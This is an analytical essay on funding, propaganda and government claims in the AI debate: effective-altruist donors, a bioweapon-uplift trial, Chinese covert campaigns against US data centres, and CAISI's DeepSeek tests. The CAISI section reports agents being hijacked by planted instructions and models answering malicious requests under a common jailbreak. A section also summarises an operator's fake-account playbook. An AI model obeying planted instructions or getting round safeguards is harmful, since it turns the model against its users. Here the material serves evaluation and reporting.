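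The Stanford Review calls Public First "primarily funded by Anthropic", which was wrong by the summer. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported at the end of June that Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, a quarter of the total. The July gift would bring its share to 40% if nobody else had given in the meantime. The total in April, when Adler donated, isn't known, so Anthropic might have been the majority donor then.

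Nobody outside Public First Action can say who gave most of the other $60 million. Defenders of the network often reply that its funding is public, which is broadly true of Open Philanthropy's grants but not of the money given to Public First Action. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that the group had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs without revealing where it came from, while campaigning for AI companies to be more transparent. Some of the hidden donors may be effective altruists, but critics can't establish that from the filings.

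Defenders also say that the industry spends more, and it did raise more for the elections. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) compared Anthropic's first gift with the $125 million that Leading the Future planned to spend. By the summer, Public First's three super PACs together had about $1.8 million in cash, while Leading the Future had $31 million.

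Sources disagree about which side spent more on candidates. Citation Needed counts $23.3 million in independent spending by Public First's super PACs and $37.3 million by Leading the Future's network, but NDTV Profit's totals put Public First ahead. Public First's largest known donor is an AI developer, so some of its money also comes from the industry.

### Paying for journalism

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of reporters at news organisations including Bloomberg, the Guardian, NBC News and TIME. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that Tarbell's donors include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and a smaller effective altruist fund. Many of the same donors also fund the researchers and campaigners whom the reporters may cover.

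Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile newsletter article, calls the programme "narrative engineering" but concedes that no public memo gives the reporters orders. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that the Tarbell Center told Semafor it keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work.

A firewall can stop a donor from changing an article, but the donor has already chosen to pay for AI reporters instead of, say, housing reporters. That choice probably leads to more articles about AI, including some on subjects its developers would rather avoid. To show that the articles are also slanted, critics would have to compare the fellows' work with that of other reporters on the same beat. If each article named the fellowship and its donors, readers could at least judge for themselves.

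Semafor also noticed that the Washington Examiner's critical article appeared around the time Semafor began asking questions about Tarbell. A reader as suspicious as The Stanford Review could take the timing as a sign that Tarbell's opponents were coordinating. Timing is weak evidence in both cases, because journalists often pursue the same story at the same time.

### Shared belief without orders

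Effective altruists reply that people who share a belief will naturally fund, hire and quote one another. Environmental charities and business lobbies do this too, and nobody needs to direct them.

They also say that their alarm came before the money. The Stanford Review's own dates give this some support. Barnes and Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's co-founder, had accounts on the effective altruism forum from 2014, eight years before METR began. The accounts don't show what either of them thought about AI then, since the movement also works on poverty and animal welfare, but they make it less likely that the two adopted the movement's outlook to please a later funder.

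Donors can have a large effect without changing any researcher's mind. If a hundred researchers hold different views about AI and a donor hires the ten most worried, all ten will be sincere, but legislators who mostly meet those ten will get a false impression of the field.

When experts have all read the same study, their agreement adds little evidence, just as one result quoted in three places shouldn't count as three. This is true whether or not they coordinated or took money from the same donor. Readers therefore learn more from counting the separate pieces of evidence than from tracing who knows whom.

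### Can chatbots help novices make biological weapons?

The claim that chatbots could help untrained people make biological weapons is a good test of the accusation, because researchers, think tanks and donors in the alleged network all took it up. A 2023 policy paper argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release for anyone to download, partly because they could provide this help. *Propaganda or Science*, an essay from that autumn, followed up the paper's citations.

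The essay found that the evidence consisted of statements by Anthropic, based on data that outsiders couldn't see, and a single experiment. The experiment had no control group, so it couldn't show whether a chatbot gave people anything they couldn't have found with a search engine. The essay also said that Open Philanthropy had funded almost all of the weak papers, and that their number created "an illusion of evidence". The 80% ransomware figure later misled people in a similar way, when several articles relied on one table.

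This criticism was largely right about the evidence. Researchers behind the experiment conceded that it didn't show existing models increased the risk, but they stood by their warning about future ones. The policy paper had also said it wasn't claiming that existing models were already too dangerous. The two sides were partly arguing about different models, so each could think the other was being dishonest.

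The essay was less convincing about motive. Smith replied that Open Philanthropy had also funded research arguing that AI is not an important contributor to biological risk. A commenter in *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a forum discussion of the criticism, mentioned that RAND, which had received its $15.5 million that spring, was already writing up a controlled experiment. When RAND published the results in 2024, it reported that chatbots had made no significant difference to the quality of teams' attack plans, which is not what a donor seeking only alarming results would have wanted.

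Better evidence about practical work came later. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* still called for experiments with clear controls. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomised trial with 153 novices. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 of them had only the internet, and the other 77 also had the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Both groups attempted harmless laboratory tasks as a proxy for the skills needed to make a virus.

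Only 5.2% of the chatbot group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% for the chatbot group and 12% for the internet group. They greatly overestimated how much these models would help these novices.

But the trial doesn't show that chatbots were useless. The percentages represent four and five people, so two more successes in the chatbot group would have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

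They therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in a further analysis, which they designed after seeing the data. They estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the chatbots could plausibly have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Participants with chatbots also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish.

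Anyone could mislead the public with genuine figures from this one trial. An industry group could quote the 5.2% and 6.6% and say that AI makes no difference, while a group that campaigns for regulation could quote the 1.4 and leave out the interval.

The trial's backing and staffing also complicate the accusation, because researchers from within the alleged network helped produce some of the best evidence against its more alarming predictions. The funders were the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), Sentinel Bio (a biosecurity funder) and the Packard Foundation, and one of the researchers worked at METR. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the team registered its main test before the trial began, which made a disappointing result harder to hide.

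The results may not hold for newer models. Participants had trouble getting accurate answers, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise wrong ones. A chatbot that made fewer mistakes would reduce both problems, but it might help less with manual skills. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot, presumably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. The trial also doesn't show how much chatbots can help trained biologists, who may be better at spotting mistakes. It left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

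Repeating the trial with current models would help settle the question, but it would have to be larger. If about 6.6% of the internet group again succeeded, researchers would need more than 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They would need fewer if newer chatbots made a much bigger difference.

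## The case that foreign states inflame the debate

A foreign government can also pay to make Americans more worried about AI, and it has better reasons than a philanthropist to hide its role. AI developers need data centres, which need local permission, and a few angry residents can sway a county board. A rival state could therefore use fake accounts, which cost almost nothing, to make people in an existing local dispute a little angrier, without having to persuade the whole country.

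The think tank FDD made this case in June 2026, warning that some nations "will employ deceptive means to stop their rivals" from building AI infrastructure. It wanted the US to sanction Chinese contractors who run covert campaigns and the officials who hire them. The same month, the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on Chinese, Russian and Iranian propaganda. According to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, the committee's letter cited an estimate that opposition had delayed or obstructed about $45.8 billion of data centre projects in Virginia alone. That estimate helps to explain why a rival might want to interfere, but it doesn't measure foreign interference because it covers opposition of every kind.

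Some accusers also claim that China pays the protesters, but proving this would require financial records. The evidence for covert posting is much stronger, and it starts with an industry other than AI.

### Fake Texans and a rare-earth plant

Lynas Rare Earths, an Australian company, produces metals that manufacturers use in electric cars, solar panels and weapons. In *The CCP’s information campaign targeting rare earths and Australian company Lynas*, Zhang (2022) called Lynas the only significant producer outside China, which supplied about 60% of the world's rare earths in 2021. Fake accounts had been attacking Lynas since March 2022. They began posting more often in June, after the company announced a $120 million Pentagon contract to support a processing plant in Texas.

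The operators posed mostly as Western women, and some claimed to be Texans. Vumetric's *Pro-China Group Uses Dragonbridge Campaign to Target Rare Earth Mining Companies* (2022) reports that the fake Texans posted in a public Facebook group of 1,200 people opposed to Lynas, where they warned of radioactive contamination.

The operators were exploiting a real dispute. In 2019 Malaysians had raised concerns about health and pollution at Lynas's refinery in Malaysia. Zhang writes that later reviews found Lynas compliant with the rules, although the document he links appears to be the company's own submission to an Australian regulator. The operators added plainly false material. One image combined a real Malaysian protest with pictures of a child near a mine in Guatemala and skin lesions from arsenic poisoning, neither of which was related to Lynas.

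They were also careless. They replied within a few days to every tweet with the hashtag #Lynas, and sometimes attacked tweets that tagged Mark Lynas, an environmental writer with no connection to the company. One account invited people to a protest whose planned date had passed three years earlier.

No real protests followed in Texas, so the accounts posted unrelated photos and pretended that some had, according to Insurance Journal's *China Digital Campaign Used Social Media to Target Mining Firms* (2022). Lynas and the Canadian company Appia, which the network attacked in June, both said they had learned of the campaign from the security company Mandiant, so it probably wasn't doing them much harm.

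The campaign did have some reach. Twitter ranked the network's posts among the top results for searches such as "Lynas pollution", so someone looking up the company could have found them without following the accounts. Zhang also mentions an investment account whose owner seemed to be real and was shocked by the allegations. One Facebook post drew 126 likes, though he couldn't tell whether they came from real people.

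Mandiant and Zhang both exposed the network in late June, but this didn't stop it. Two months later, Lynas's chief executive, Amanda Lacaze, told The Japan Times (2022) that the company was still finding and reporting bot posts every day.

Investigators weren't equally sure who was responsible. Zhang, a researcher at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), attributed the operation to the Chinese Communist Party. John Hultquist of Mandiant told Marketplace (2022) that the Chinese government was "probably our primary suspect". Four years later, FDD stated without qualification that China had run the accounts.

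Mandiant warned at the time that similar campaigns might target other industries that mattered to China, according to CyberScoop's *Chinese influence operation aimed to protect Beijing’s stake in rare earth mining*. Mandiant called the network Dragonbridge, while others call it Spamouflage Dragon, the name of Nimmo's example of a Category Two operation. The network's engagement on YouTube and Google's blogging service was still low in 2024, according to *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024* (Butler, 2024).

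### Promoting DeepSeek

In January 2025 Chinese state-linked accounts posted about AI directly, but they celebrated it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released new models on 20 January and claimed to have developed parts of them far more cheaply than its American rivals. Taipei Times (2025) carried a Reuters report on research by Graphika, the company where Nimmo once worked. Graphika found that Chinese diplomats, embassies and state media spread coverage of the launch on X, Facebook, Instagram and two Chinese platforms, and promoted the idea that DeepSeek was challenging American dominance.

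Graphika saw a small rise in posts on X comparing DeepSeek with ChatGPT right after the release, and a much larger rise from that Friday through the weekend. The following Monday, Nvidia's market value fell by $593 billion, a record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street.

The order of events would look the same whether Chinese accounts helped to cause the crash or everybody was simply reacting to a surprising product. By then, DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's store, and investors could try it for themselves. Graphika didn't estimate how much of the extra discussion came from state-linked accounts.

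Most of this activity wasn't covert, either. An embassy praising a Chinese company under its own name is ordinary publicity, which Nimmo's definition of an influence operation would exclude. The exception was a video on a YouTube channel that behaved like those in Shadow Play, a covert network of at least 30 channels that ASPI had identified in 2023. Graphika used the finding to advertise its paid monitoring service, so it has a reason to make state activity sound important, but anyone could check the embassies' posts.

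The DeepSeek episode shows that China has more than one interest in what people believe about AI. Darren Linvill, who studies foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, said in Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) that China tends to care much more about what Americans think of China than about what they think of their neighbours. He added that Chinese state media seemed keener to promote China's data centres than to attack American ones.

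### Data Center Bandwagon

In June 2026 OpenAI described the first known case of a covert Chinese campaign using its models to interfere in the American debate over data centres. It had banned a group of accounts whose users wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese, usually asked for English text, and hid their location because OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China. OpenAI named the campaign "Data Center Bandwagon".

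The operators asked ChatGPT for comic strips and short comments about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power stations in advance to be available. They wanted these to argue that data centres were pushing up the price and that households would end up paying. Fake accounts then posted the comics and comments on X next to links to real news stories.

The operators hid who they were and selected the facts that suited them, but the stories they linked to were real, ordinary local journalism. Tom's Hardware's *X busts 200,000-strong Chinese bot farm* mentions The Southern Maryland Chronicle as one of the sources. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* notes that the auction covered in several of the linked stories had reached its price cap and still fallen short of the grid operator's reliability target.

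OpenAI could see more than the posts, because the operators also used ChatGPT to edit their work reports. One of these laid out a plan for Facebook:

1. Create believable people with daily lives, and post about lifestyle and current affairs to establish them.
2. Have the accounts interact with one another so that their posts look popular.
3. Combine ordinary posts with paid advertisements, and keep testing topics, formats and audiences.
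4. Keep backup accounts, and separate the accounts' activity so that Facebook doesn't notice the coordination.

This method takes more patience than the one used against Lynas, where accounts were exposed because they posted identical messages. But contractors write work reports partly to impress someone, so this one may exaggerate, and OpenAI didn't report finding a Facebook audience built this way.

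OpenAI concluded that the operators probably belonged to the social media team of an unnamed private Chinese technology company that works for provincial governments. The conclusion is plausible because China has a commercial market for such work. In November 2024, Google removed hundreds of fake news sites run by four Chinese public relations firms, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Google disrupts global pro-PRC influence campaign*.

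A provincial client is not the national leadership. The contractor's users also tried to insult Chinese dissidents, and posed as immigrants to encourage a former Chinese police officer living in the US to criticise America. Data centres may have been one of several jobs, and the contractor may have chosen the subject itself because it was already popular. FDD nevertheless described the operators as "working on behalf of Beijing", and presented the campaign as Beijing testing its messages. OpenAI had referred only to influence operators from China.

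OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity, but it didn't rate this campaign on the Breakout Scale. It says the operators posted on several platforms, although its examples come from X. If the operators did use several platforms, the campaign would fall in Category Two under Nimmo's rules, even if nobody read the posts.

### Tech and Tariffs

The second group of users in OpenAI's report produced cartoons and comments against American trade and technology policy. AsiaOne's *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026) describes a cartoon of Donald Trump swinging a hammer at a wall labelled "Global Future". The users specified that Trump should appear and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, should not. They also wanted material in Italian, Japanese and the written Chinese used in Taiwan, so Americans weren't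 their only audience.

One user called the accounts he ran a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. Others asked for help assessing the risks from protests and crowds in Shanghai. OpenAI took this as a sign that they had links to China's police, but couldn't establish who employed them.

OpenAI says this group was probably part of the same network as a set of X accounts that had claimed since late 2025 that their owners' ChatGPT data had been stolen. The evidence is indirect. None of the X accounts seemed to have posted anything written by ChatGPT, but one reposted the group's material, and accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other.

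OpenAI called the claims of a data leak "entirely false". Only OpenAI can check its own systems, but it also has the most to lose from a real leak. Readers had other reasons to doubt the claims, because the accounts making them were new, had few or no followers and told variations of the same story. If OpenAI is right, this was the only plain disinformation in OpenAI's two cases.

"Tech and Tariffs" did receive a rating, Category One, because the activity stayed on one platform and most of the posts got little or no response. OpenAI still thought the timing was significant. China's 2021 five-year plan named rare-earth materials as a priority, and the attacks on Lynas followed in 2022. In late 2025 the party adopted recommendations for a new plan that gave AI a similar status, and the attacks on OpenAI followed. That could be a pattern, but Chinese plans name many industries, so two matches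 are not very surprising.

OpenAI can also detect only operators who use its products. It had reported in February that a Chinese covert programme relied mainly on Chinese models that operators could run on their own computers, and OpenAI would not see a campaign written with those models. The two cases therefore can't show how common such campaigns are.

### China's answer

The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that it wasn't familiar with OpenAI's research and firmly opposed "any groundless attacks or smears against China". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times published a longer reply, *OpenAI’s China-linked ChatGPT accounts claim lacks evidence, reflects US anxiety*, in which experts called the accusation "baseless" and said that OpenAI wanted a scapegoat for America's strained power supplies and ageing transmission lines.

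Global Times made good use of OpenAI's own admission that the campaign hadn't spread. That admission undermines the idea that China created the opposition, but it doesn't show that the accounts didn't exist, because a real campaign can fail. One of the experts, the industry analyst Ma Jihua, argued that Chinese AI companies have no incentive to run such campaigns. But OpenAI had described a contractor with government clients, not an AI company, and a contractor has an incentive to run campaigns it is paid for.

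Outsiders can't settle the matter because OpenAI published screenshots and a description of the prompts but not the account data it based its attribution on. China's government could have offered to investigate the contractor, but OpenAI hadn't named it, so the government would have had trouble finding it.

### Alethea's three layers

Alethea conducted a wider survey, monitoring foreign media and social media accounts from January to June 2026. *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) sorts the findings into three layers: state media openly criticise data centres, covert operations invent stories about them, and content farms produce AI-generated posts in bulk. Alethea stresses that the local opposition is real and that foreign states didn't create it.

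Open coverage in state-run media is the best documented. Alethea counted roughly 700 mentions in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state outlets, or about four a day. China Daily ran the headline "AI boom sends electricity bills in US skyrocketing", and the Russian broadcaster RT covered local resistance to data centres. Iranian outlets wrote about pollution and alleged links to Israel.

Four mentions a day is not many for the state media of three countries, particularly on a subject that American newspapers also cover constantly. Alethea gives no figure for comparison. In its summary, Alethea describes the 700 as mentions in outlets "pushing anti-data-center narratives", but in its list of press coverage it calls them mentions of data centres, which could include neutral reports. Alethea also found about 46 Chinese articles that presented China's construction as a success and America's as a failure.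 These articles fit Linvill's view that Chinese state media are mainly interested in promoting China.

The clearest fabrications come from covert operations. A Russian operation that researchers call Storm-1516 targeted the Firebird data centre, which is under construction at Hrazdan in Armenia and uses Nvidia's chips. It published a story on a web page imitating the technology site TechCrunch, claiming that a magnitude 7.4 earthquake would hit the area within 35 days. Seismologists can't predict earthquakes anywhere near that precisely. A week later it published a second story on an imitation of Gizmodo, under a real journalist's name, arguing that the project's power supply and cooling were inadequate and that the investment was "economically unsustainable".

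A spokesperson for Iran's Revolutionary Guards spread the earthquake story. On Nimmo's scale, an operation can reach Category Five when a prominent public figure spreads its story, but this spokesperson represents a government friendly to Russia, which hardly proves that the story had fooled an independent audience. Alethea published no figures for how many people read either story.

The Armenian case is also weak evidence that foreign states inflame the American debate. Alethea describes the data centre as a flagship of Armenia's move towards the West, which would give Russia a reason to attack it even if Russia didn't care how quickly American AI developed. In the other covert example, the pro-Kremlin Telegram channel Rybar published a post called "America against data centers" about noise, floodlights and rising bills. Rybar also dismissed OpenAI's report and insisted that the resistance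 was "organic". It had its own reasons to say so, but Alethea agrees that the resistance is organic.

The third layer may not involve a government. Alethea traced Facebook pages with names such as "Life in Oklahoma" and "Only in Montana" to Bangladesh, where anonymous operators were sharing AI-generated pictures opposing data centres. It also found TikTok accounts posting almost identical news videos with computer-generated voices. Alethea doesn't tie any of them to a state, and its advice to companies mentions "financially motivated slop". People who run such pages can earn money from whatever makes Americans click, and would presumably switch to another subject if it paid better.

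Even so, these pages could reach more Americans than the state-run accounts do, because their operators make money only when people view the pages. Alethea argues, without offering measurements, that one AI-narrated video is unlikely to change anyone's opinion but that a hundred shown in the same area could.

In the August version of its analysis, Alethea added the ChatGPT comic strip to the third layer and wrote that its makers had designed it to look like the work of a Maryland news outlet. OpenAI had said only that the comic drew on reporting by a regional paper. The difference is considerable, because illustrating a newspaper's story doesn't involve the fabrication that impersonating the newspaper does. Alethea may have had other evidence, or the detail may have changed in retelling.

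### X's 200,000 accounts

Only about 200 of the 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts that X reported in late August 2026 had posted about American AI and energy policy. These accounts used names such as Thomas Jackson and Patricia Robinson, and shared stories and cartoons about data centres and electricity bills. X didn't call the claims false, and it described the debate as legitimate.

X didn't say who ran the accounts, why it suspected China, how many people had seen the posts, or what the other 199,800 accounts had been doing. TNW notes that the announcement had 3.2 million views, so it almost certainly reached far more people than the fake accounts did.

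Headlines went beyond the available evidence. Axios's headline announced that China was "secretly fueling" Americans' anger, although the article included several reasons for doubt. The full headline of TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* described the accounts as having "thousands of followers". DiResta writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that politicians were soon describing 200 accounts within a larger network as 200,000 accounts manufacturing opposition to data centres.

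To find the posts, Linvill searched Clemson's data from suspended X accounts for #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. The search returned 90 posts, all from a few days in January. He identified at least 59 accounts, none of which had received any engagement, and concluded that "No real humans saw these posts about data centers".

His conclusion goes slightly beyond his data. A post can be seen without receiving a like or a reply, and 59 accounts are less than a third of X's 200. The post count is probably also incomplete. TNW reports, from a spreadsheet it hasn't seen, that each account posted two or three times before X suspended it. At that rate, 59 accounts would have produced at least 118 posts, so some posts presumably didn't use the hashtag. Still, the missing accounts would have to be very different from these 59 for the campaign to have succeeded.

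If X suspended the accounts within days of their first posts, they had been gone for about seven months by the time X disclosed them, and they can't have contributed much to events that summer, such as the freeze on data centre construction in Texas. The state's governor, Greg Abbott, said that China was trying to influence the debate but that he had acted after listening to constituents. A governor would be unlikely to say that Chinese bots had influenced him, but the timing supports his account.

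Outsiders can do better than this when platforms release their data. In October 2022 Twitter gave researchers the posts from six fake networks aimed at that year's US elections, three of which it had connected to China and three to Iran. DiResta's team at Stanford counted 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, or 84%, had received no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements, and researchers with only a screenshot and a hashtag could have missed it.

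### One campaign, counted three times

OpenAI's June report, Alethea's updated analysis and X's announcement overlap heavily, so treating them as separate evidence of a growing Chinese effort means counting one January campaign several times. Linvill recognised posts from OpenAI's report among those that X displayed, and called the two "very, very clearly connected". DiResta also thought that they involved some of the same network. Alethea's comic strip came from OpenAI's case too.

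The overlap makes the attribution to China somewhat stronger, because OpenAI and X hold different records. But neither company has published enough of its records for outsiders to check the attribution, and both have money at stake.

| Source | What it could see | What it couldn't see, or didn't publish | Its own interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users' prompts and work reports; public posts | Campaigns that used other companies' models | Builds data centres, and was a target itself |
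| X | Its accounts' login and device records | Reach, operators and evidence for the link to China | Its owner, Elon Musk, needs data centres for his AI companies |
| Alethea | State media and public posts | Audience figures; its software's reasons for calling posts coordinated | Sells monitoring to companies that face such campaigns |
| Linvill | Saved posts from suspended accounts | Posts without the hashtag; who ran the accounts | Studies foreign campaigns for a living |

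Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told Business Insider that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a big technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. Jim Prosser, a communications consultant who once worked for Twitter, told Axios that such companies now wanted to change the conversation by talking about a Chinese "psyop". The companies can benefit from the accusation even when the propaganda has failed, because it makes residents who complain about their bills look like dupes.

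OpenAI openly reported the lack of engagement, though, which a company that only wanted to discredit its opponents could have left out, as X did. Linvill's finding is persuasive for a similar reason. A successful Chinese campaign would have made his field look more important, but he called this one a "non-story". DiResta also has an interest, since she helped to run the kind of research that she wants platforms to support again, but her main warning, that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact", is right regardless.

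People who fear a larger campaign can reply that investigators catch the clumsiest operators first. New accounts with no followers and identical posts are easy to find, while a patient operator with a convincing Facebook persona may not be. This argument has some merit, since Alethea says that earlier stories from Storm-1516 have reached US lawmakers, so at least one operation can achieve much more than the January bots did. The possibility of undiscovered campaigns is a reason to keep looking, but it doesn't show that such campaigns have inflamed the debate.

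These cases run only to early September 2026. X suspended 13,000 more accounts in October but published too little about the suspensions to add much. All of the covert campaigns concerned data centres, trade policy or particular companies, and none promoted fears of human extinction or called for a pause in AI development. Iran's open media came closest, describing the building of data centres as a reckless race between great powers. A pause that bound only American developers would help China more than a few delayed permits would, so it would make sense for China to support one covertly. But OpenAI and X published what they had found about energy and trade, and Alethea set out to study data centres, so the absence of a pause campaign from their reports is weak evidence about whether one exists.

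## The case that governments use AI risk claims against rivals

Governments also warn about AI under their own names, and critics accuse them of picking warnings that justify what they already want to do. A regulator can steer buyers towards a domestic chip by calling a foreign one unsafe. A trade ministry can restrict a foreign model more easily after describing it as a security risk. A defence ministry that has fallen out with a supplier over a contract can call the supplier a threat instead of admitting the dispute.

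Officials can spread such claims without fake accounts, because reporters cover what a government says about national security whether or not anyone has checked it. Companies may also act on a warning that has no legal force, because they don't want to explain to a regulator why they ignored it.

Officials reply that the risks may be real and that they often can't publish the proof. If an agency explained how it had found a hidden function in a chip, the manufacturer would learn how to hide the next one better. That is a reasonable answer, but an official with no evidence could give it too. Readers therefore have to judge each claim separately, and the amount of public evidence differs greatly across four disputes from 2025 and 2026.

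### China's summons of Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device. According to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025), the CAC claimed the chip was vulnerable because it contained technology for tracking it and shutting it down remotely. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits.

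The CAC based its claim on statements by US lawmakers and unnamed American AI experts, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*. The lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking and location features, and the experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking technology was already mature.

The lawmakers' demands are weak evidence that the H20 has a tracking function. If anything, they suggest that it doesn't, since lawmakers have less reason to demand a feature that the chips already have. The experts' remarks would be stronger evidence if the CAC had named the experts, so that others could ask what they had seen. A company can also know how to build a tracking function without having put it in a particular chip.

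Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (Fortune, 2025). The company would have said this even if it were false, because admitting to a backdoor would have ended its sales in China and probably in many other countries.

The regulator had also asked Nvidia for something nearly impossible to provide, which was proof that its H20 chips had no backdoor. China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China asked the company for explanations and "relevant proof materials". Nvidia could hand over designs and software, but a suspicious regulator could still claim that there was a backdoor elsewhere.

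The CAC was in a much better position to prove its claim than Nvidia was to disprove it. Chinese companies owned H20 chips, so Chinese engineers could have recorded what the chips transmitted and looked for commands that switched them off. If they had found one, laboratories in other countries could have repeated the test on their own chips. But the CAC cited no such test. Even Pan Helin, a sympathetic member of an expert committee of China's industry ministry, cautiously discussed what would follow "if Nvidia's chips really have backdoor risks", according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025).

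Critics can point to the timing. Washington restricted H20 sales in April and let them resume about two weeks before the summons, so Chinese companies would soon be able to buy the chip again. Beijing may have wanted to push them towards Chinese suppliers, or to gain leverage in its negotiations with Washington. But a regulator who was sincerely worried about the chip would also have acted just before large numbers of them arrived. Although the summons didn't ban the H20, it gave any Chinese company choosing between Nvidia and a domestic supplier a good reason to choose the domestic one.

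### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

Two months later, the US government published a warning about a Chinese product, with much more evidence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had tested models from DeepSeek. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

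CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some of them public and others built privately by CAISI with universities and other federal agencies. The headline results all favoured the American models, but the announcement left out details needed to interpret them.

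| What CAISI compared | Headline result | What the announcement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking tasks | The best US model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model | Whether this means per cent or percentage points |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance | What the other US models cost |
| Hijacking, where someone plants instructions to divert an AI agent from its task | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to obey | How often the US models obeyed |
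| Openly malicious requests, combined with a common way around safeguards | R1-0528 responded to 94%, the US models to 8% | Whether the US models had extra filters around them |
| Misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many | Who decided which statements were misleading |

The missing rates matter most for hijacking. "Twelve times more likely" could mean a rise from 0.5% to 6% or from 5% to 60%. A company deciding whether to trust an agent with its email would react very differently to the two.

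DeepSeek's defenders can object that the comparison wasn't like for like. OpenAI and Anthropic run GPT-5 and Opus 4 on their own computers and can screen requests before the model answers them, while developers who download a DeepSeek model have to add that screening themselves. If CAISI tested DeepSeek without screening and the other models with it, screening accounts for some of the gap between 94% and 8%. Separate results for gpt-oss, which anyone can also download, would show how much.

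The models' ages may also have contributed. DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and a few months can make a difference in this field.

Lutnick's conclusion also went further than the tests supported. CAISI compared one Chinese company's models with those of two American companies, so its results don't cover other foreign models, such as French or Canadian ones. A model that follows a stranger's malicious instructions is badly protected, but that doesn't show it was built to harm Americans. The results on party narratives come closest to showing political influence, but they concern the model's answers and can't explain why it is easy to hijack.

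Outsiders can repeat much of this work. DeepSeek publishes its models, so anyone with enough computing power can rerun the public benchmarks or design a new hijacking test. They can't rerun CAISI's private benchmarks, but keeping those private meant DeepSeek couldn't have trained its models on the questions. The 35% difference in cost depends on which American model CAISI picked and could disappear with different tasks. The gap between 94% and 8% is so large that it would probably appear in some form in most reasonable tests.

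CAISI did the evaluation because Donald Trump's AI Action Plan required it to assess Chinese models. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) drew attention to the label "adversary AI", which would be hard to derive from benchmark results. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, can also penalise the companies whose models it evaluates, because it keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration has considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on the list because of risks from open-source models.

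The government also had a commercial reason to worry. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. The count started from a low base because R1 came out that month, but developers were clearly adopting the models despite their weaknesses.

### Accusations of copying

By 2026 American officials were also accusing Chinese laboratories of copying American models through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The officials alleged that the Chinese laboratories did it without permission and disguised who was sending the questions.

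AI companies made the first accusations. The Next Web reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek in February, and that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that he wrote that the government had information indicating that those responsible were mainly in China. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes his reference to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

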